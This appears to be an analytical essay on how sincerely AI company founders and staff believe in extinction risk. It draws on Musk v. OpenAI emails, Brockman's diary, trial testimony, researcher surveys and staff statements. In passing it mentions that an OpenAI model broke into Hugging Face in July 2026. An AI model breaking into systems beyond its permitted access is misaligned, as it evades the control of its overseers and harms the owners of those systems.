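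Missing context can nearly reverse a quotation's meaning. Musk's lawyers quoted the notes of that September call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless repeated Musk's version in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. OpenAI's post is also selective, since it answers several diary passages that Musk's lawyers used but leaves out Brockman's lines about getting rich.

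### What the founders wrote about danger and control

*OpenAI Email Archives*, on the web forum LessWrong, is the most complete collection of the emails. It begins with a message from Altman to Musk in May 2015, three months after Altman's blog post about the threat to humanity. The message shows that Altman was making the safer-hands argument in private before OpenAI existed. He had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided it almost certainly wasn't. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should build it first.

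In June Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would mention this. Musk's reply was about the corporate structure. Altman's letter was more explicit about the danger than OpenAI's launch announcement three weeks later, which is evidence against the theory that the founders invented the danger as advertising. But Altman wanted Musk's support and knew that he feared AI, so writing to him privately about the danger was also a good way to win that support.

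The emails also help to explain OpenAI's retreat from openness. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay by Alexander that argued against giving AI to everyone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware might otherwise build an unsafe version. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". When OpenAI dropped the promise of openness from its tax return for 2018, it was doing what the two men had privately agreed on two years earlier, so the change doesn't show that anyone's beliefs had faded.

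The founders wrote more often about who would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By the summer of 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same fear about Musk. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, recorded that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

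Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control" of the for-profit company he was planning with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, though he expected his share of the board's votes to fall to about a quarter. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Two people who worked closely with Altman could not tell what drove him, which is a reason for caution in inferring his motives from interviews.

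Musk withdrew his offer minutes later and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published many of these messages to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company as long as he ran it. Musk's side cites his ultimatum as proof that he defended the charity. Both accounts could be true, since he defended the nonprofit most firmly after losing the argument over control.

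Explicit references to extinction are rarer. On the September call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" is short for existential risk. He was helping to choose a legal structure at the time and did not explain the term, which suggests the others on the call already knew it.

Brockman made his clearest statement about extinction risk in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, asking for more work on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and he thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Someone who believed all of this could fear extinction and still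 want to grow as fast as possible.

OpenAI's safety researchers also had some influence over how it raised money. That month Altman told Musk that the researchers had "a lot of concerns" about a plan to raise funds by selling a new cryptocurrency. He wanted to consult the whole staff before going further. The company abandoned the plan within weeks, although Musk had also turned against it and the founders later said they had lost enthusiasm for it too.

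### What they wrote about money

In the first email, Altman wrote that the technology would belong to the world, but the people building it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". In June 2015 he suggested giving researchers shares in his firm, Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. But in 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees to a for-profit subsidiary that offered them a capped return, which tied their wealth to the company's success.

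At first, some recruits had to accept less than they could earn elsewhere. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new hires a $175,000 salary and a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was worried about "such a large paycut". This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which workers who care about a mission will accept lower pay. But when Altman heard that DeepMind planned large counteroffers, he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, even though he thought they were "all motivated by the mission". A few months later, Musk advised going higher.

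In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that "the idea of financial return" within two or three years had driven their decisions. They thought their shares were good enough, so they had not objected to Musk's control. They compared this failing to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. This is a good example of self-interest distorting judgement without anyone lying, and the two men noticed it themselves.

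### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept electronic notes that Musk's lawyers call a diary. In September 2017 he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

The exact date of that entry matters because if Brockman wrote it before Musk withdrew his terms on 20 September, he was weighing an offer that everyone knew about, whereas a later entry looks more like a plan he was hiding. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote it just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. But a note about whether to accept Musk's terms would make more sense before Musk withdrew them.

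Brockman's diary entries for 6 November 2017 are the most disputed. By then he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit. After talking with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

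Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, saw this as evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk, and left the question to a jury.

OpenAI says Musk had demanded a formal commitment to the nonprofit, including two more board seats for himself and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not leave for some time. Brockman thought that accepting these terms and then converting the company would be dishonest, so they never accepted. The longer extract supports this reading of the line about a lie, because right after it Brockman drafted what they could truthfully tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

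Brockman predicted that Musk would be right to call them dishonest if they later turned the nonprofit into a for-profit without him. This is harder for OpenAI to explain, because it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By then, though, Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms, and Musk had not replied.

In another line, "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", Brockman was giving a reason not to remove Musk from the board, though it sounds like a confession when quoted alone. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, connects the line to Brockman's testimony that he and Sutskever had considered removing Musk but decided against it because it felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission.

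On the stand, Brockman had to read some of the entries aloud. Feedbagel's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit* quotes him as calling this "very painful" and saying he was not ashamed of any of them. According to Random Chaos, a news-summary site, his stake in OpenAI was by then worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked whether he would return $29 billion of it to the nonprofit. Brockman declined, saying that he had held the stake since before ChatGPT raised its value and that he had helped build the world's best-funded nonprofit. The Verge's *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026) adds that he told a prospective donor he was personally giving $100,000, but never did.

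All this is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but it does little to show that he didn't fear extinction, because none of the published diary entries is about whether AI is dangerous.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Witnesses can be punished for lying, and lawyers can confront them with their old emails. But everyone who testified in 2026 knew how much money was at stake, so their testimony is weaker evidence of what the founders believed in 2017 than the founders' writing from that time.

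Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control and profit for himself. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, Musk said he might pass it to his children.

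Musk came across poorly as a champion of safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed documents contradicting his testimony and confronted him about calling the company's safety team "jackasses". He also admitted that he did not know what safety cards were, although his own AI company issues them. Not knowing about his own company's safety documents suggests that his often-stated fear of extinction has had little effect on how he runs xAI. The insult is less telling, because someone can fear extinction and still think a particular safety team is useless.

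Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He later signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return because, he said, he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that the board was concerned about Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to its oversight. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*) and denied trying to deceive the board.

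Sutskever's testimony is more credible because it could have cost him money. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* puts his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had reason to protect the company's reputation, though he also runs a competitor. If he and Toner are right, Altman's public statements about extinction, whether alarming or reassuring, are weaker evidence of his beliefs, but their testimony doesn't show which of those statements he meant.

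### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Gold and Delouya reported for CNN that she said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which was about timing.

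The legal cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI persuaded the jury that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. Musk's account of being deceived may have hurt him on this point, because he had testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled".

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman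 had stolen a charity.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks such appeals rarely have a chance because the time limit is usually a clear rule. Even if Musk won his appeal over the time limit, it would probably take another trial to determine what the founders had promised and whether they broke those promises.

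### What different authors would have written

Each passage below looks different depending on what its author believed about extinction and how much he wanted to be rich.

| Passage | Believes, cares little for money | Doesn't believe | Believes and wants to be rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to Musk, May 2015: AI can't be stopped, so someone other than Google should build it first | Looking for the least bad option | Pitching to a rich man who is known to fear AI | Worried, and planning for startup-style pay |
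| Brockman's diary, September 2017: "what will take me to $1B?" | Hard to explain | Asking what he really cares about | Asking about one of his two aims |
| Brockman to Musk, January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | Explaining why OpenAI needs more safety work | Telling a donor what he wants to hear | Afraid of a race, and keen to win it safely |

Brockman's two passages are more informative together than either is alone. An observer might start by giving each of the three kinds of author a one-in-three chance. If, to use invented numbers, 5% of believers who care little for money would write the diary line, compared with 50% of each of the other two kinds, then after reading the line the observer should put the chance that Brockman cared little for money at about 5% and split the rest equally between the other two kinds.

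We can update these estimates with the email by assuming that 40% of believers would write it, and 20% of nonbelievers would too, because Musk was a donor who liked to hear such things. The chance that Brockman both feared extinction and wanted to be rich then rises to about 63%, and the chance that he didn't believe in the danger falls to 31%. If he had written the same sentence in his diary, where perhaps only 2% of nonbelievers would pretend to believe, the chance that he didn't believe would fall to about 4%.

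The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Sutskever. He described reducing existential risk as the company's purpose during a practical conversation, and Zilis noted Brockman's remark that Sutskever had given up millions by leaving Google. Altman's sincerity is harder to judge. He wrote privately about the danger before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have made it up for its customers, but he was writing to someone whose support he wanted. He told Musk in 2022 that he had never held shares in OpenAI, so if he had another motive, it may have been power or status rather than money.

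Brockman most resembles Ben, the invented engineer who fears extinction and took the job for the pay, though he may have been more like Dev, who only pretends to fear it. Most of these messages date from before OpenAI had 100 employees. They show that some of its founders both feared extinction and wanted money from the beginning, so a later interest in money doesn't by itself show that the fear had faded.

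## What researchers and company staff say they believe

The court records show what a few founders wrote when OpenAI was small. The thousands of people who later joined the AI companies left no comparable record. The evidence about their beliefs comes from large surveys, whose respondents mostly work at universities, and from statements that a few of them chose to make.

### Asking for a probability

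AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it contacted everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 for about 15 minutes' work. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

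Respondents imagined that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
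|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents gave the highest probabilities when asked about extinction through loss of control, although that is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. Anyone who gives that a 10% chance should give at least 10% to extinction from AI for any reason. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this means very little.

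Wording mattered even more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is essentially a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

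AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that each respondent was asked two of the four questions, and that all four produced similar medians. This is a good reply to the objection that one badly worded question created the result, but a weaker reply to the worry about examples. All four questions asked for only a percentage, and people who have never thought about the matter may well put down a small round number.

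The repeated surveys are better evidence of change. The median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers its 2024 survey, sums up the prospect as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI researchers as a whole have therefore not clearly become less worried since 2016. If worry fell inside the companies over those years, a general change of mind among AI researchers is unlikely to be the reason.

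These surveys mostly compare different people in different years, so they can't show whether individuals changed their minds. One exception is a 2019 survey by another team, which went back to people who had answered in 2016, apparently for the first time in research of this kind, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). It found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Nobody has published a survey that goes back to the same staff at an AI company.

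Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Those in industry were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, giving it a median of 12.75% against 10% in academia. People in industry were also less likely to reply. That alone would not change the overall median, because combining two groups with the same median leaves it unchanged. But it would matter if the busiest or most secretive people in industry had different views from those who answered. A bigger problem is that "industry" covers every kind of firm, so someone who improves a shop's product recommendations counts the same as someone training models at Anthropic.

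### Asking for the greatest worry

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. In June and July 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 researchers with AI-related papers in a large online archive and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, 5,318 people completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those responses. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk.

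No single worry dominated the answers. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3%, was about a third as common as malicious use, so its low share suggests less dismissal of the risk than it might seem to on its own.

The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though AI Impacts would have treated some of those fears as part of the same danger. Because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, between 4.0% and 8.4% of respondents named at least one of these three worries.

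Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She reports that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry. But researchers in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of university researchers.

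### How both results can be right

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Similarly, a driver may say that their biggest worry about their car is the cost of repairs and, when asked, put the chance that they will one day die in it at 1%. Both answers are sincere, and neither could be inferred from the other.

AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who said it deserved extreme concern. So when AI Impacts asked about worries, its respondents answered much as UCL's did. More than half of those it asked also thought that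 people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also have other objections to AI Impacts' approach. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves them no room to describe risk in another way. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their criticism of forecasting is reasonable, and Grace and colleagues agree that being an expert in AI doesn't make someone an expert forecaster. But that criticism matters less for a study of belief, because a bad forecast can still be an accurate report of what someone thinks.

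UCL's question has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't capture anyone's second worry. If every researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance but worried more about something else, the share naming it would be zero. If 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the share would be 3%. On average, the first group would consider extinction more likely, yet UCL's question would make that group look unconcerned. The survey was also available only in English, and its sample included social scientists and people who merely use AI in other fields.

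Still, the UCL result raises doubt about how firmly people hold the 5% belief. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 400 million deaths on average, far more than almost any other harm on UCL's list could cause. Someone who fully believed that number and judged harms by their size would probably name extinction first. Many researchers may give the number when asked and then rarely think about it again. The wish for more safety research suggests that the answer is sincere, but most of AI Impacts' respondents did not think that working on the alignment problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The belief seems to have little effect on what they do, which is part of what critics mean when they say that the companies' founding belief has faded.

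### Surveys inside the companies

No one has published a representative survey of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic about extinction risk. The few surveys that come close are small and cover people who were likely to be worried.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and let them state their employer. Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger defined the catastrophe as a future drastically worse than it could have been, which is broader than extinction. The 44 people came from at least half a dozen organisations, so the figure for any one employer is based on only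 a few answers. The safety researchers who replied were much more worried than the typical author of AI papers, but the survey did not cover engineers at the same companies who worked on other things.

Conjecture, a small London company founded to work on alignment, surveyed its own staff in 2023 and published the 23 replies. Their risk estimates were far higher than those of AI Impacts' respondents, which is unsurprising given that Conjecture's leaders were campaigning about the danger. The survey suggests that belief in the danger can still be widespread at a small firm, but it can't show how growth affects that belief.

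A July 2026 letter provides a rough minimum for concern at the larger companies. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Even if all 1,300 had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up about 13% of the two companies' combined staff that year, and the actual share was lower because some worked at Meta. Some employees who worry about extinction may not have signed, and some who signed may have had other reasons for wanting slower development.

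### Leo Gao's account of OpenAI

Leo Gao, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI through several years of growth, gives the most detailed description of what ordinary staff think. He was commenting on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay which argues that a company might risk the end of the world even if every employee would rather it didn't. The essay points out that for a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy.

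Hiring is one way this could happen. Suppose the true risk of a project is 10%, and five equally able applicants estimate it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average estimate is correct, but if the two most worried refuse to join, the average among the three who do is 6%. The company's staff then underestimate the danger, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

Gao thinks something like this happens at OpenAI and calls selective hiring "very real". Many people who take extinction seriously refuse to join, and many who do join leave because they find the work so stressful. Gao guesses that, as a result, "the vast majority" of people at OpenAI don't take existential risk from AGI seriously, and that probably a majority don't take AGI itself seriously either.

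Gao's remark about AGI may explain much of the lack of fear, since people who don't expect machines to outdo humans have little reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. The UCL survey found a similar link among researchers in general. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

Another participant found it "insane" that the heads of AI companies warn of extinction while most of their own staff are unconcerned. Gao thought this was normal, suggesting that the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones and that for most people "their job is just a job". On this view, colleagues who disagree about the fate of humanity don't need a taboo to stop them from arguing about it, because they care about their pay, their families, and whether their coworkers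 are pleasant.

Growth makes a shared belief harder to maintain. Gao writes that any company of more than ten people has to work constantly to keep its culture, and that hiring becomes much harder if every recruit must share the company's outlook. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year since Gao joined. People arriving from Google or Amazon brought those companies' habits and clustered with others from the same company, forming what Gao calls "little googletowns and amazontowns".

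OpenAI's headcount slightly more than doubled each year between late 2023 and March 2026, which supports the part of this account that outsiders can check. In a company that doubles annually, at least half the staff at any time have been there for less than a year. In Harrison and Carroll's model, established employees share one culture and pass it on to newcomers. A newcomer who spends the day with other people from Amazon may instead absorb mostly Amazon's culture.

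According to Gao, quite a few people at OpenAI, especially senior ones, are no longer driven by money. They want to do something great in machine learning, enjoy writing code, or like being part of something important. Very able people who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years to retire or start companies. Those who stay for other reasons still count as mercenaries, but outsiders who look only for greed would miss them.

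If Gao is right, most of OpenAI's staff don't fear extinction and feel no need to say they do. Critics who accuse AI researchers of faking this fear must therefore mean the smaller group who profess it.

Gao's estimate begins with the words "my guess", and when someone asked what it was based on, the exchange produced no count or poll. Gao works on safety and may set a high bar for taking the risk seriously. A colleague who would write 5% on a survey and never think about it again might not meet that bar, so Gao and AI Impacts could both be right. Gao also wrote when GPT-5 was OpenAI's current model, well before one of the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in gave staff who had never thought about losing control of AI a reason to do so.

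It is also unclear whether OpenAI lost employees who worried about extinction risk by accident. One person replied to Gao that indifference had not always been normal there, and that the company has in effect filtered out worried people if they avoid applying or feel sidelined once hired. Gao answered that people rarely lose their jobs for caring about existential risk. Gao knew of only one arguable case, Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and its circumstances were complicated. Most of the others, Gao said, felt unhappy or sidelined and chose to leave. Both sides agree that the makeup of OpenAI's staff changed, and they disagree mainly about how much management caused it.

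### The statements of September 2026

Senior researchers at Anthropic gave a very different account after Coxon's resignation. Hubinger said that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, claiming to speak for colleagues as well as himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, as writing that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. Marks was posting in a personal capacity. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

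Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". He was speaking in one of a series of videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind said in the videos that their fear was sincere and not marketing.

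Nanda's figure is similar to what AI Impacts found, but Hubinger's is much more alarming once the time periods are considered. Nolan notes that Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% median answer to a survey question about losing control of AI. That question set no time limit, whereas Hubinger meant the next ten years. AI Impacts' median for the next hundred years was 5%. Even if all of that risk fell within the first decade, Hubinger's estimate would be more than twice as high. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about half a percentage point per decade, roughly a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate.

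Marks's and Gao's claims about AI developers in general conflict unless they mean different things. Marks says developers believe that AI *could* cause extinction, while Gao says they don't regard it as serious. Both might be true of someone who puts the chance at 1%. The two also work at different companies. Coxon, who had worked at both, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel locked in a race. Coxon was criticising both companies and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic on this point, so this comparison is some of the best evidence that the belief is more widespread at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

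These statements are good evidence that some people at the companies hold the belief, including people in charge of important safety work, but they can't support an estimate of how widespread it is. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all work on safety, and probably talk mostly to people who do the same. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reports that several current and former employees joined in the warnings, but several people are a tiny fraction of more than 5,000. Palisade's videos came from people who wanted to warn the public, and an engineer who thinks the fear is silly would have had little reason to make one.

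### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the most influential employees are also the most worried, and the views of recent hires may matter less than their numbers suggest. That would also be evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is a story told to recruits, which insiders gradually stop believing.

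Marks gave no figures, and the pattern doesn't hold among AI researchers in general. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 56.3% among those with more than 10,000 citations, a rough measure of standing. Researchers with long experience were slightly less worried, with shares of 51.4% for those with at least ten years in their field and 48.0% for those with at least twenty. Citations and years of experience aren't the same as rank in a company, but if Marks has described Anthropic correctly, something about the company must produce the difference.

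Promotion could produce it if Anthropic favours people who share the company's fear. Anthropic tries to hire for commitment to its mission, and it may promote on the same basis. But that would also reward people who are good at showing commitment, such as Chloe, the invented engineer who repeats what everyone says at lunch. At OpenAI, worried people seem less likely to be promoted. Gao says that the company promotes those whose work is obviously useful to it, and that alignment research gets a boost if it improves products or prevents embarrassing failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". In Palisade's videos, employees likewise said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. All these people worry about safety and may resent how their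 side has fared, but their accounts agree, and nobody has offered comparable evidence that worry helps anyone's career at OpenAI.

Senior people may also feel freer to talk. A team leader with valuable shares and a public reputation can withstand brief embarrassment, while a new engineer may not want to take the risk. Speaking up had political consequences in September 2026. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers backed the extinction warning and the Pentagon rejected it. If freedom to speak were the whole explanation, junior staff would be just as worried but quieter, and the gap between them and senior staff would disappear in an anonymous survey.

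Coxon, however, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. So seniority may make people more open with colleagues and more guarded with journalists, because a senior person's remarks can embarrass the whole company. Social pressure at Anthropic may also lead junior staff to sound more worried than they are. If so, an anonymous survey would show a wider gap than Marks has noticed.

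Another possibility is that senior staff know more, because they see unreleased models and reports of failures before other people do. Axios spoke with dozens of people inside the AI companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Some survey evidence also connects knowledge with concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In AI Impacts' survey, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

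But worry can also cause people to think about a subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. On their general question about long-run outcomes, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought little both gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Yet they also report that 71% of the first group gave such an outcome more than 10%, against 34% of the second. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because almost nobody between the two groups could then have given an answer above 10%. If senior staff are worried because of inside information, a junior employee given the same access should become more worried too, and the gap between senior staff and others should have narrowed after July 2026, when everyone learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has published the figures needed to check either prediction.

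The simplest explanation is that senior people joined earlier. Anthropic's first employees chose a small company that had little to offer except its mission, and those who stayed have had the most time to be promoted. To use the invented figures from earlier, suppose 80% of the first 300 employees took extinction risk seriously, as did 30% of the next 5,000, and nobody left or changed their mind. If 200 of the early employees and 300 of the later ones now hold the 500 senior posts, half of the senior staff take the risk seriously, compared with 31% of the other 4,800 employees. Senior staff would then be more likely to worry about extinction even if the company had ignored beliefs when promoting people and senior staff knew nothing that others didn't.

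This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because Anthropic has grown so fast that early employees almost certainly hold a larger share of its senior posts than of its other jobs. It would be wrong if recent senior hires were as worried as long-serving senior staff, or if new junior hires were as worried as the first ones were. If it is correct, Marks's remark supports both sides of the argument about whether the founding belief has faded. Anthropic's leaders would still hold that belief, but the employees below them would be less likely to share it, and some of those employees will eventually replace them.

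## Choices made when money or a career was at stake

Anthropic now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, notes that Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money ahead of the mission. Dev, the hypothetical engineer who joined for the shares, could easily give the same answer as Anna, who fears extinction, but if she gave up her shares, he would be much less willing to do the same.

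### How much a sacrifice can show

Giving up shares is a costly signal, an act that someone without the belief would be much less likely to take because it costs them something. Its strength depends on how much more likely believers are to do it than everyone else, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

odds after the act = odds before × (chance a believer would do it ÷ chance anyone else would).

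Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of employees who believe in extinction risk would give up their shares in protest, compared with 0.1% of other employees. Believers are then 20 times as likely to do so. An observer who initially gave even odds that a particular employee believes in the risk should be about 95% confident after seeing that employee give up their shares in protest.

Now suppose a colleague stays. Because 98% of believers and 99.9% of everyone else would also stay, the observer's confidence that the colleague believes in the risk should fall only from 50% to about 49.5%. Staying is therefore almost no evidence of what one person thinks.

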